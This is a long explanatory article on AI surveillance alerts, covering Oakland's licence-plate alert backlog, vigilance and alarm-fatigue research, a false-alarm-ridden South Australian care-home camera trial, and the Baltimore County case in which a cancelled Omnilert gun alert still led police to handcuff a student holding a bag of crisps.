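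Serious cases can take far more than that. In one example from the annual report, an Oakland helicopter crew received an alert about a robbery vehicle that a reviewer could have checked in three minutes. The crew spotted the car from the air, but it fled, and a county aircraft and county ground units helped detain three people in another city, Hayward. Oakland officers then had to travel there to take over the investigation.

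Hiring more people to review alerts doesn't help much if there are too few officers to respond. Urquiza said the control room noticed a stolen vehicle moving in a pattern that suggested robbery, but had nobody free to send. The car appeared again the next day, and this time a team followed it. The people inside committed a robbery while officers were monitoring them, and the officers later arrested three suspects and recovered two guns.

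The camera's location also matters. The Los Angeles alerts described earlier came from cameras in patrol cars, so an officer was already nearby for each alert, and each car received only about one every two days. KESQ's *LA police commission OKs suspension of Flock cameras amid contract talks* (2026) reports that those alerts led to 74 arrests. A camera on a pole in Oakland may detect a car when there is no officer for miles.

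### Busy hours

An average of 126 alerts an hour doesn't show how much busier rush hour is than the middle of the night. Suppose nine reviewers are on duty and can together handle 180 alerts an hour. At the average arrival rate, the Erlang C formula predicts an average wait of 16 seconds. But if 240 alerts arrive each hour from 5 to 7 p.m., 120 are waiting by 7 p.m., and the last of them will wait 40 minutes. If arrivals then drop to 120 an hour, the team needs another two hours to clear the backlog, so it is behind for four hours in total.

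An alarm flood is a period in which alerts arrive faster than a person can assess them. Its effects last longer than the flood, and floods are likely to come at bad times. Heavy traffic produces more plate reads, and one fleeing car can trigger alerts from many cameras in a row when staff are busiest with the chase.

Oakland's plan for 1 to 4 a.m. was based on the idea that fewer alerts arrive during quiet hours. If the stolen-plate and stolen-vehicle alerts were spread evenly over the day, there would be 75 an hour during that period, enough to occupy 37 officers. If traffic at that time were a fifth of the average, there would be 15 an hour, which seven or eight officers could answer. The plan might have worked on a slow night, but it would not have caught thieves who drove only during the day.

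### Answering the urgent ones first

Control rooms can put urgent alerts ahead of routine ones. Suppose Oakland had seven reviewers and half the alerts were urgent. Without priorities, alerts would wait three minutes on average. With priorities, urgent alerts would wait about 33 seconds and routine ones about 5 minutes 20 seconds. The overall average would still be three minutes because ranking the alerts doesn't reduce the work, but it's worth doing if the ranking is accurate.

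With six reviewers, urgent alerts get quick answers, and the 133 alerts left unanswered each day are all routine. If urgent alerts rise to 120 an hour, they take up all six people's time, and nobody ever opens a routine alert. Engineers call this starvation. It can happen without anyone deciding to ignore routine alerts, because staff always take the most urgent alert next.

Plate alerts also compete for officers with emergency calls, which take priority, so a small increase in emergency work can remove almost all the capacity for alerts. Suppose a city has 100 officers on duty and emergency calls keep 95 of them busy. The other five can respond to 10 alerts an hour. If the work from emergency calls rises by 5 per cent, it takes up 99.75 officers, and the capacity for alerts falls from 10 an hour to one every two hours.

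Oakland's policy has much the same effect as starvation, except that the department made the decision openly and published it. Police respond to alerts for felony vehicles, but patrol doesn't respond to alerts for stolen plates. A resident whose plates are stolen can at least find out that no officer is likely to come when a camera reads them. But the policy treats a stolen plate on an abandoned car the same as one on a car that robbers are using. In one 2025 armed robbery case, Oakland police found that the suspects' car had switched plates, and earlier camera readings helped them identify it.

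### Alerts that expire

An alert about a moving car can lose value while it waits, which Erlang C doesn't account for. If the alert waits three minutes, a reviewer spends three minutes checking it and an officer needs ten minutes to get there, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could be 13 kilometres away by then. It may also have parked around the corner, so some late alerts are still useful.

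Many systems push old alerts off the screen or close them. If alerts expired after ten minutes, the queue for the six overworked reviewers would no longer grow without limit. It would never hold more than about 21 alerts, the average number that arrive in ten minutes. But six people can still answer only 120 alerts an hour, so at least 133 a day, or nearly 49,000 a year, would expire before anyone looked at them. A manager who checked only the length of the queue would find nothing wrong.

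Far more alerts go unanswered when officers have to visit each one. Ten available officers could make 20 half-hour visits an hour, so they would miss 84 per cent of Oakland's alerts.

The order in which staff answer alerts also matters. If a team is 20 minutes behind and always takes the oldest alert first, every alert it opens is 20 minutes old, and it spends the whole shift checking places that cars have already left. Taking the newest alert first would get some alerts a prompt answer, but others would never be answered.

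### More crime than the city could answer, or the same cars again?

People have drawn opposite conclusions from Oakland's figures. The investor Garry Tan, in *Flock Found More Stolen Cars Than Oakland Could Chase*, argues that the cameras worked and that Oakland has too few officers to deal with the crime they detect. He points out that robbers and car thieves use stolen plates to avoid being identified, so alerts about stolen plates are potentially valuable.

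Carscoops (2026) quotes a critic, Bryan Culbertson, who says that thieves stole only 3,000 cars in the period but Flock sent 70 times as many alerts, which made the system "useless noise". He says most of the alerts were repeats. Flock's chief strategy officer, Rahul Sidhu, had said that any department with limited resources would struggle with that many alerts.

Stolen cars did set off repeated alerts, but far fewer than Culbertson's 70 per car. That figure seems to come from dividing about 210,000 alerts from the second half of 2024 by 3,000 cars. But 187,120 of those alerts were about stolen plates, which thieves can take without taking the car. Only 23,179 were about stolen vehicles, or roughly eight per car. The number of cars is also uncertain. Urquiza said that Oakland averaged more than 40 stolen vehicles a day in 2023. At that rate, over 7,000 would have been stolen in six months,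 which would mean about three alerts for each.

Tan's argument also has a gap, because he treats each alert as a crime that the cameras found. Los Angeles had about 8.5 alerts for each plate. At that ratio, Oakland's 653,566 stolen-plate and stolen-vehicle alerts in 2025 would have come from about 77,000 plates, or 211 a day. Answering each plate once would occupy between four and five officers instead of 37. Both sides could therefore be partly right, because repeats could account for nearly nine-tenths of the workload while the city still had 20 times as many plates to check as felony-vehicle alerts.

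Another pattern in the two annual reports suggests that stolen plates and stolen vehicles need separate explanations:

| Alerts per million plates read | July–December 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen vehicle | 123 | 52 |
| Stolen plate | 990 | 971 |

The alert rate for stolen vehicles fell by more than half, as one would expect if car theft was falling, but the rate for stolen plates hardly changed. A similar number of stolen plates may have remained in use. But misread plates and outdated records would also produce alerts in proportion to traffic, regardless of changes in crime. Oakland downloads its general hotlists at least once a day, so an owner who gets a plate back in the morning could keep triggering alerts until the next update, or much longer if nobody removes the entry.

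Urquiza said that carjackings fell from about 40 a month in the first half of 2024 to about 20 after the cameras arrived, and he presented this as part of broader changes in how the department works. The cameras may well have contributed. But patrol officers weren't receiving the stolen-plate and stolen-vehicle alerts, so the decline provides little evidence about whether answering them would be worthwhile.

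Oakland's published outcomes aren't much help either. The annual report lists 425 "success stories" for 2025, including 162 arrests. It gives the number of recovered vehicles as 174 in one place and 25 in another. Some of the successes came from detectives searching old plate readings, so dividing the total by the number of alerts would not give a success rate for alerts.

To show whether Tan or Culbertson is right, Oakland would need to publish how many different plates triggered the alerts, how many of those plates were still correctly listed as stolen, and how often a first alert led to a recovered car. It would also need to know how many good leads expired because no officer was free. The control room may already have some of that information, since Urquiza said it now uses a task system that records work nobody had the resources to do.

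Staff could answer much of the question by picking 400 stolen-plate alerts at random and checking whether the camera read each plate correctly, whether the listing was current, and whether the same plate had already triggered an alert that week. At three minutes each, this would take one person 20 hours, and the resulting percentages would be accurate to within about five points. Tan would have a strong case for more officers if 300 of the 400 were new sightings of plates that were still stolen, but more officers would be the wrong request if 300 were repeats or mistakes.

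## How do people behave when there are too many alerts?

Reviewers get tired, learn which alerts are usually wrong and start to skip them. They can also act on an alert that a closer look would have ruled out. The queue formulas don't account for this behavior, because they are based on the assumption that a reviewer judges the hundredth alert of a shift as carefully as the first.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

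Companies sell alerts as a way to spare people from watching screens all day, a task people do badly. The classic evidence comes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who began studying in 1943 why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he devised. Volunteers watched a pointer that moved like the hand of a clock and had to report its rare double jumps. Their accuracy fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

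According to Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, Mackworth also found that a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Feedback is hard to give in a control room because usually nobody knows what the operator missed.

Psychologists still disagree about the cause. An operator who reports fewer real events may have become more reluctant to report doubtful ones, or worse at telling real events from harmless ones, or may have looked away. In this invented example, all three produce the same number of missed events:

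| | Real events reported | Harmless events reported |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the shift | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 |
| Later, if the operator is more reluctant | 6 of 10 | 3 of 90 |
| Later, if the operator is worse at telling them apart | 6 of 10 | 9 of 90 |
| Later, if the operator looks away a quarter of the time | 6 of 10 | about 7 of 90 |

*Beyond detection rate* criticises vigilance research for relying largely on single measures such as detection rate. Studies that also count false reports have disagreed since 1963 about why operators miss events, although Hemmerich and colleagues note that recent ones point mainly to reluctance to report and lapses of attention. This matters for anyone buying equipment, because sharper pictures might help an operator who can't tell a theft from a hug, but they won't help one who isn't watching the screen.

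*See no evil*, by Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues, reviews studies in which some camera operators used newspapers and crosswords to cope with boredom. In one British study, round-the-clock monitoring of 11 cameras detected no incidents in three weeks. The laboratory tests that Klein and Feltmate chart had about 30 signals an hour, which would have come to 15,120 over the same period. Real surveillance may therefore be harder than the tests, since people are less likely to notice rare targets.

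Operators may also have too much to watch. Hodgetts and colleagues cite control rooms with up to 50 screens to monitor at once, and cases of one person responsible for as many as 175 cameras. Avigilon's *Enhancing Human Attention Span With Self-Learning Video Analytics* (2023) summarises a 2008 experiment in which observers missed 20 per cent of targets on four displays and 60 per cent on nine. If each display showed 10 targets, observers would catch 32 of 40 on four displays and 36 of 90 on nine, so the five extra displays would add only four detections.

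Hodgetts and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people detected less when there was more to see, whether in one scene or spread across several, so the number of screens is only part of the explanation. Trained operators also tend to pick one feed and watch it on a separate screen, which makes the task manageable but leaves the other feeds unwatched. Their choice depends partly on experience and partly on prejudice, and young men in hooded tops get a lot of the attention. In *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (2026), people who work with such footage describe the same difficulty in deciding which screen to watch. One, who searches hours of recordings for a few seconds of video, said, "I can't blink, or I'll miss it".

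An alert can direct the operator to the right screen, but it is also an interruption. While the operator deals with it, events continue on the other screens, and afterwards they have to work out what has changed. Hodgetts and colleagues report that interruptions slowed people's decisions in a simulated military surveillance task, and that the effect lasted longer when the workload was high. A false alert that takes three minutes to judge therefore delays the operator's other work by somewhat more than three minutes.

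### Where does the twenty-minute claim come from?

Security companies often claim that operators miss most of what happens after about 20 minutes. Avigilon, which sells video analytics, says that guards "will miss up to 95 percent of all activity" by then, and attributes the figure to a 1999 study by Green.

That source is *The Appropriate and Effective Use of Security Technologies in U.S. Schools* (Green, 1999), a guide to school security by Mary Green of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Green mentions tests at Sandia "20 years ago", which would be around 1979, but reports no experiment of her own. She says that after 20 minutes most people's attention had fallen "well below acceptable levels". Her passage on monitoring gives no detection rates and doesn't name the experiments or who ran them. The 95 per cent figure does not come from that passage.

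The 20-minute figure may well come from a real measurement, but without the original study nobody can check how many screens people watched, what they were looking for or what counted as acceptable. In *How Many Camera Views Can Be Effectively Monitored?*, a discussion on the video surveillance site IPVM, one participant asked for the "name/author/year of a real study". One person promised to look for French references and another gave his own estimates of how many cameras an operator could handle, but nobody produced a study for the 20-minute figure.

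Ambient.ai still uses a milder version of the claim. *The Human Ceiling*, a page on its website, gives 20 minutes as the point at which detection becomes unacceptable, and cites both Mackworth and the 1999 guide. Mackworth's results support an early decline, and Hodgetts and colleagues mention one in tasks lasting only 10 or 12 minutes. But Mackworth's subjects detected fewer double jumps of a pointer, which is very different from missing 95 per cent of everything on a screen.

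Green's practical advice has held up better than the number. She suggested that guards look at a screen when something prompts them to, such as a person asking to enter a locked door. That kind of prompt is nearly always genuine, but AI video alerts are often much less reliable.

### When most alerts are false

From March 2021 to March 2022, South Australia's health department trialled cameras and microphones in two care homes, with software that tried to detect falls, screams and calls for help. According to IFSEC Global, the software sent text alerts to an outside monitoring centre, whose operators didn't view the footage. They contacted the carers, who had to check for themselves whether anything had happened.

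The health department and the homes had expected about 10 false alerts a day. iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms* reports that they got about three times as many. Many came when carers dropped to one knee to help a resident. In October 2021 the project introduced a "sit fall" alert intended to recognise crouching, but the system mistook kneeling carers for falls, and false alerts rose sharply.

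In the final months of South Australia's aged-care camera trial, staff "were no longer able to respond to every alert", according to the consultancy PwC's official evaluation, quoted in InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts*. At least once, they did not respond to an alert about a resident who really had fallen. The government told the Parliament of South Australia that the trial cost A$839,564 and that the cameras were still in place but no longer operating (*Aged-Care CCTV Trial*, 2022).

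By then, the software had improved. It detected 22 per cent of actual events late in the trial, compared with 2 per cent at the start. But it still missed 78 per cent, so carers could not treat a lack of alerts as a sign that everyone was safe. They had to keep checking on residents as before and answer the alerts as well. (Residents minded less than the staff did, and some found the extra visits comforting.)

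Psychologists had studied this reaction long before the trial. In the 1980s, Shlomo Breznitz warned people of something unpleasant that then didn't happen, and found that they reacted less strongly to the next warning. In the 1990s, James Bliss and his colleagues had people work on a task while alarms of varying reliability went off. For most people, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were true, a habit known as probability matching.

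Probability matching seems like a sensible compromise, but it is a poor strategy when all the alerts look alike. Take 100 identical alerts, of which 30 are real. Checking a false one costs one point, and missing a real event costs either ten points or one:

| Strategy | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer all 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Answer 30 at random | 231 | 42 |
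| Answer none | 300 | 30 |

Answering 30 alerts at random is never the best choice. If the first alert is worth checking, so is the next, because it has the same chance of being real. But real staff may have good reasons to answer only some alerts: they may have time for only 30, or the pictures may show which ones are worth checking. A logged response rate of 30 per cent could therefore result from bad judgement, good judgement or a shortage of people.

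False alarms may damage trust more than missed events do. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that several experiments found this, including one by Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley in 2007. In that experiment, people did a tracking task while an automatic aid helped them monitor another system. Frequent false alarms made them less willing to act on the aid's warnings and to rely on it when it gave no warning. Frequent misses mainly made them less willing to rely on it when it gave no warning.

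However, most of these experiments used difficult detection tasks. A 2006 comparison found that on easy tasks, misses and false alarms did similar harm to trust. Carers in the care homes could often dismiss alerts easily, since a carer who has just knelt down knows that nobody fell. This suggests the number of interruptions may have mattered more there than any subtle loss of confidence.

The two kinds of error can also occur together. In a 2024 fault detection task, when an AI both missed a fault and highlighted an unaffected area, the harm was greater than the sum of the harm from each error alone. In surveillance, an equivalent would be a camera that zooms in on a harmless man at the gate while someone else climbs the fence.

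### When is ignoring an alert reasonable?

An alert is worth checking if the chance that it is real, multiplied by the value of catching a real event, exceeds the value of the time spent checking. If a carer takes five minutes to check a fall alert and one alert in 200 is real, finding each real fall takes an average of 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours. If one in ten is real, it takes 50 minutes.

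If a care home decides that reaching a fallen resident quickly is worth 10 hours of a carer's time, and answering an alert takes 5 minutes, staff should answer when the chance that the alert is real is above 5 ÷ 600, or 1 in 120. Ignoring alerts would be reasonable if 1 in 200 were real, because staff could do more good by spending the time with other residents, but it would be negligent if 1 in 10 were real. Staff who ignore alerts therefore aren't necessarily lazy or badly trained, and telling them to try harder won't make the alerts more worth answering.

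Once staff stop answering alerts, nobody records whether the alerts are real, so staff may not notice when the software improves. Staff who gave up when one alert in 200 was real could still be ignoring them when one in 50 is. Somebody could prevent this by checking a small random sample of ignored alerts every week and telling staff the result.

It also matters who decides. Oakland's decision about stolen-plate alerts is public, so people in the city can challenge it. A tired carer who stops answering the phone at 4 a.m. may be making the same calculation, but managers and residents' families may still believe someone is responding.

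### Believing an alert that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it properly. People may do this because they are in a hurry, assume the system has detected something they can't see, or fear blame for overruling it. Having a person check alerts before any response therefore helps only if that person can recognise a mistake and has time to look for one.

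Some mistakes are hard to recognise even without pressure to agree. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) asked volunteers to review pairs of faces that commercial face-recognition algorithms had wrongly matched. The volunteers caught some of the errors, but were less likely to do so when the algorithm used a stricter threshold, probably because the wrong matches that pass a strict threshold show people who look very alike.

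In a hypothetical example, a lenient threshold produces 1,000 false matches and reviewers catch 80 per cent, so 200 get through. A strict threshold produces 100 false matches and reviewers catch only half, so 50 get through. The strict threshold still lets fewer through, but each false match is two and a half times as likely to get past the reviewer. A manager who tightens the threshold therefore can't assume that reviewers will catch the same share of false matches as before.

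The volunteers hadn't seen the algorithm's decisions, so the experiment measured how difficult the pictures were without the effect of automation bias. Reviewers who are told there is a match could do worse. Hodgetts and colleagues note that expectations affect what operators notice, so someone watching for fights between rival fans may be more likely to miss pickpocketing. Similarly, a person who reads the label "gun" on an alert before looking at a blurry picture may be more likely to see one.

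Careful checking also takes time. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing AI agents whose work sometimes contained unflagged defects. When people found and fixed a defect, they had spent 62 per cent of the task without typing, compared with 43 per cent when they missed it. Longer tasks were also strongly associated with success, but eye movements were not a reliable sign of it. The tasks didn't involve cameras, and the study doesn't prove that forcing people to wait would improve their work, but it is a good reason not to judge reviewers by clicks per hour.

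Overloaded reviewers are strongly tempted to hurry because it is the easiest way to clear a backlog. Cutting each check from three minutes to one would reduce the staff needed to review Oakland's license plate alerts from 6.3 people to 2.1. A team can therefore clear its queue by checking less carefully, and its managers will see shorter waits while reviewers accept false alerts and dismiss real ones.

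A control room could test for automation bias by asking reviewers for a judgement before and after they see the system's assessment. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), an experiment with cybersecurity alerts, recorded each time participants changed their judgement after reading an AI's explanation. Such changes can be improvements, so the control room would also need to know which alerts were real. If reviewers often changed a right answer to a wrong one, the system would be misleading them.

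### Both mistakes in the same room

A railway control room might get 300 loitering alerts a week, of which three need a response, and one gun alert a month. Staff would soon learn to close the loitering alerts after a glance. The gun alert would be unfamiliar and frightening, so they would pass it to the police at once.

Gun alerts may be less reliable than loitering alerts. If somebody carries a visible gun through the station once in 20 years and the software detects it, staff will receive about 240 false gun alerts for each true one. About 0.4 per cent of gun alerts would then be correct, compared with 1 per cent of loitering alerts. Because gun alerts are rare, staff might need years to learn this from experience.

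It is still right to look at a gun alert immediately, even if it is almost certainly false, because missing a real gun could be catastrophic. The same weighing of likelihood against harm justifies ignoring a loitering alert. But it doesn't justify treating the gun as confirmed, because the response can also do harm, as when police stop an innocent person at gunpoint.

So a single measure of trust in the system isn't very useful. A survey could find that staff trust it moderately on average, even if they believe all the gun alerts and almost none of the loitering alerts. Training staff to be more sceptical could make them miss more people who need help on a platform, while training them to be more trusting could lead them to send armed officers more often when the system mistakes an umbrella for a gun. Telling staff how often each type of alert has been right would address both problems.

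### Refineries, hospitals and computer security

Other industries had this problem earlier. Before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, operators faced a flood of alarms while trying to understand what was wrong with the plant. Hospitals have reported deaths in which staff missed or silenced the alarms on patients' monitors.

True alarms can overwhelm people just as false ones can, as the refinery shows. One fault can set off many correct alarms, much as one stolen car can trigger several plate readers. But refinery operators know the plant and can use instruments and controls to investigate, while camera operators usually know nothing about the person on the screen and can't make him turn around. A nurse can generally check an alarm by walking to the bed, but when a plate alert arrives, the car may already have left the area.

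Cybersecurity analysts have a job closer to that of surveillance staff. They judge software alerts on screens, many of them false, about strangers who may be trying to hide. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes alert fatigue as a persistent problem that affects the quality of analysts' decisions. But a suspicious login usually leaves a record that an analyst can still investigate an hour later, while a person seen on a station platform may be gone by then.

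The cybersecurity evidence is also less precise than it can seem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a paper with "99% False Positives" in its title. That paper is a qualitative study of analysts' views, so the number is not a measured error rate for the industry. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment* proposes an experiment on alert triage with 25 students and 15 practitioners, but leaves it for future work because of limited resources and the need for ethics approval.

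### How many true alerts do staff miss?

There seem to be no published figures from a working control room for the share of true AI video alerts that staff ignored or wrongly dismissed. The recent experiments on face matching, train systems and AI agents each cover part of the problem, but none followed surveillance staff through a normal shift with real alerts.

The South Australian evaluation found "at least one" unanswered fall but gave no total from which to calculate a rate. At Willesden Green, supervisors left some alerts unacknowledged, and Transport for London did not report how many of those were real. In the IPVM discussion, one participant said operators spent about 48 hours in one month reviewing about 3,000 alerts from 100 cameras, or slightly less than a minute per alert. He reported two apprehensions and "no missed real events", but didn't explain how anyone would have known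 about a missed one.

The missing figure matters because a system can fail at either stage:

share of real events that get a response = recall × share of true alerts that staff answer

If the software in the care homes detected 22 per cent of events and staff answered half of those alerts, staff would respond to 11 per cent of events. Doubling the software's recall would raise this response rate to 22 per cent, and so would getting staff to answer every true alert. But if the better software also sent so many false alerts that staff answered only a quarter of the true ones, the response rate would still be 11 per cent.

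The French committee recommended testing software with staged events. If nobody warned the carers on duty, these tests could also measure how often carers respond to alerts. For example, if the software reported 12 of 20 staged falls and carers came to nine, the software would have missed eight falls and carers would have failed to respond to three alerts.

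## How can an alert cause harm after staff have cancelled it?

Even when staff quickly and correctly cancel an alert, it can still do harm if somebody else acts on it. This happened on 20 October 2025 at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Taki Allen, aged 16, had a bag of Doritos and was waiting outside with three friends for a ride home from football practice. Omnilert software, which searches school camera footage for guns, flagged him as possibly armed. Safety staff cancelled the alert within two minutes. Seventeen minutes later police arrived, pointed guns at the group and handcuffed Allen.

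### From 7:04 to 7:23

Most of this timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The dispatch time comes from the complaint in a lawsuit the four students filed a year later, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety managers and a police liaison officer review the alert and cancel it |
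| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

According to the official timeline, staff cancelled the alert before the search, but the cancellation didn't stop the police. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag for gun* places the cancellation after the search. The order matters because the obvious remedy for a late cancellation would be faster review, and staff had already reviewed this alert in time.

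### Who received the alert, and what could they do?

An Omnilert employee looked at the picture before the alert went out. Omnilert's customers can review detections themselves or pay the company to do it, and Baltimore County chose to pay, according to Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023). A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner, for its article *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips for a weapon*, that the reviewer forwarded the image because it "closely resembled a gun being held". The school system's safety staff then received the picture, a short video and the camera's location. According to the complaint, they recognised the object as a bag of crisps.

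The two reviews therefore gave opposite answers. The video may have helped the school staff. Omnilert's reviewer also had a strong reason to forward a doubtful picture, because people could die if a real gun was rejected, while a picture of a bag of crisps should take somebody else two minutes to check.

| Who | What they received | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's reviewer | A picture the software had flagged | Reject it or forward it |
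| School safety staff | The picture, a short video and the location | Validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it |
| Principal and other school staff | The alert, then the cancellation | Nothing in the system, because their copies were "for awareness purposes" |
| School resource officer | A screenshot from the principal, according to the complaint | Call the precinct |
| Local precinct | The officer's call | Send patrol cars |

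Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Omnilert says all of them also received the cancellation. The cancellation came as a separate text message, so the original alert stayed on their phones. The principal opened the alert, followed the link to the video, paused the video and enlarged the picture. According to The Baltimore Banner, state investigators concluded that someone using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand could overlook the cancellation message.

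According to the complaint, the alert was next shared as a screenshot, outside the alert system. A screenshot shows a student and an object but not whether the alert has been cancelled, and Omnilert can't send a cancellation to recipients it doesn't know about. The police then sent officers to deal with a threat that their own liaison officer had helped rule out 15 minutes earlier. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, has asked why none of the ten police recipients told the officers on their way to the school, and no official account explains this.

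The principal's doubt also got lost as the alert was passed on. The principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article. If that second-hand account is right, the description changed within six minutes from a picture of something that might not be a weapon to a suspicious person with a weapon.

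### What did the inspector general find?

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education received complaints that the system was ineffective and targeted students of colour. It sent its report to the county's superintendent in November 2025.

The office found no bias in the software. It said that the software doesn't use race or gender, and that the position and angle of Allen's hand had triggered the alert. Omnilert's spokesman had also mentioned the lighting and the colours on the bag. If the hand was the main cause, training the software to recognise crisp packets wouldn't help much, because students hold phones and wallets in the same way.

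The explanation rules out software that uses race directly, but not software that makes more mistakes about some groups, perhaps because its training pictures included few people with dark skin. To check for that, investigators would need to compare how often the system wrongly flags students of different races, allowing for how often the cameras film them. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also questioned whether the principal would have contacted police if the students had been white, which investigators couldn't determine by studying the software.

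The office was more critical of the training. School officials told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before Omnilert went live, but they supplied no attendance logs, so the office couldn't verify this. The office found that the school system had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training. UA.News, again citing Ars Technica, reports that the principal had received no Omnilert training.

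The school system's rule was that only its safety office could validate an alert and call the police. However, WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's warning that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police become involved. The rule also wasn't well understood, so it isn't surprising that a principal got it wrong. A school system spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol, then clarified on the Thursday after the incident that administrators should deal directly with central security staff.

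The report gives the number of cameras as 9,500, although the school system had put it at "over 7,000" a month earlier. The surveillance system had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required them to contact the police. The contract costs $2.6 million over three years, or about $90 per camera per year.

The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training school executives and police twice a year. The school system agreed to adopt the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that November.

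### What does the lawsuit add?

The students sued on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials, according to the *Omnilert* page of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the organisations representing the students. The claims include unlawful search, false imprisonment and negligence. The students want damages and an order barring the county's schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

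These are allegations, and no court had ruled on them when the case was reported that month. On four points they go further than the official accounts:

| Question | Official accounts | The students and their lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Did the principal know about the cancellation? | She noticed it only after police had cleared the school grounds | She "overrode" it |
| Were there rules for false alerts? | Safety staff validate or cancel every alert | There were "no standards or protocols" |
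| How many alerts were false? | Fewer than 1% required police | More than 99% were false positives |
| Did the officers have the picture? | They acted on "the information provided at the time" | They had it but didn't review it before drawing their guns |

The most important question is whether the principal knew about the cancellation, because she could not have overridden it otherwise. Engel used the word "override" in an interview with WMAR-2 News. The complaint, as IBTimes UK reports it, says only that the principal didn't acknowledge the cancellation notice, so she may not have seen it. The inspector general's version rests at least partly on what the principal told investigators. She also said she had tried to contact safety staff, which would be odd if she already knew their decision.

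The complaint quotes messages that the school resource officer and the principal exchanged afterwards. He wrote that it was a "bag of chips not a gun", with a laughing emoji, and she replied, "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking". This is a shocking response to teenagers having guns pointed at them, but it slightly supports the view that she thought she had asked for a check. The phone's message records and Omnilert's logs might show when she opened the cancellation, which would be much better evidence.

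The claim about standards quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for gun* (Griffith, 2026) seems too broad, because the school system had a procedure and its safety staff followed it. The stronger complaint is that the procedure didn't prevent someone outside the safety office from restarting the response.

The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* attributes the 99 per cent figure to the inspector general, but this is also a reinterpretation, because the reported finding concerns alerts that needed police. If the software flags a realistic toy gun and staff recognise it as a toy, the alert doesn't need police, though many people would consider the detection reasonable. Most of the alerts were probably false, but the exact share isn't known.

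In 2025 Omnilert said that its system "operated as designed". It has since apologised to the students and says it will respond to the complaint in court. It argues that the system should send anything that could be a gun to trained people, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". That is a good rule, but whether people can follow it depends partly on how Omnilert's own messages work.

The schools and the police declined to comment on the lawsuit, but the school system told TMZ that it still uses Omnilert in every school.

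### Did too many alerts cause the failure?

It would be easy to blame alert fatigue, given how many of the alerts turned out to be harmless. The evidence for this is weak. Engel says the county gets 12 false positives a day. This is a claim by one side's lawyer, but it fits the inspector general's "thousands" of alerts, and it allows a rough estimate of the workload:

- If each review takes two minutes, the safety office spends 24 minutes a day on false alerts.
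- Across the county's 180 or so school campuses, a typical school has one false alert about every 15 days.
- Each of the 9,500 cameras produces one about every 26 months.

Willesden Green station had about 2.3 alerts per camera per day, roughly 1,800 times as many, although its system was designed to detect many more kinds of event. Baltimore County's safety staff had a far shorter queue than Oakland's, and they reviewed the Kenwood alert promptly and correctly.

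The principal didn't behave like someone with alert fatigue either. She opened the alert, enlarged the picture and passed it on, whereas staff with alert fatigue tend to close alerts without looking. Automation bias is at least as plausible an explanation, since the picture had reached her as a gun alert. So is fear of ignoring a gun at her school.

The volume of alerts could still have contributed. Nearly every alert ends in a cancellation, so recipients may stop reading the cancellation messages. Some police officers were evidently familiar with false alerts. According to the complaint, one told the students that "AI is not the best" and another swore about "Omnilerts". Any doubt this experience had created about the system didn't stop them from drawing their guns.

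To show that fatigue contributed, investigators would need to know how many alerts the principal had received in the previous weeks, how many she had opened and whether she usually read the cancellations. None of the published accounts includes this information.

The number of alerts matters more clearly in another way, because each false alert is another opportunity for the cancellation to fail. At 12 a day, the schools would have had about 6,600 false alerts in the 18 months before the incident. Kenwood is the only known case among them in which police pointed guns at students after a cancellation. A failure rate of 1 in 6,600 would be excellent for most office procedures, but at this volume it would mean another such incident every 18 months. (One case is too few to estimate the rate with any confidence.)

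### Why not make the software less sensitive?

Nine months before the Kenwood incident, the same product, Omnilert's gun detection, raised no alert for a real handgun at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the school's cafeteria, killing Josselin Corea Escalante, who was 16, and then himself. NewsChannel 5 reports that Antonyous Henin, a student injured in the shooting, has sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system.

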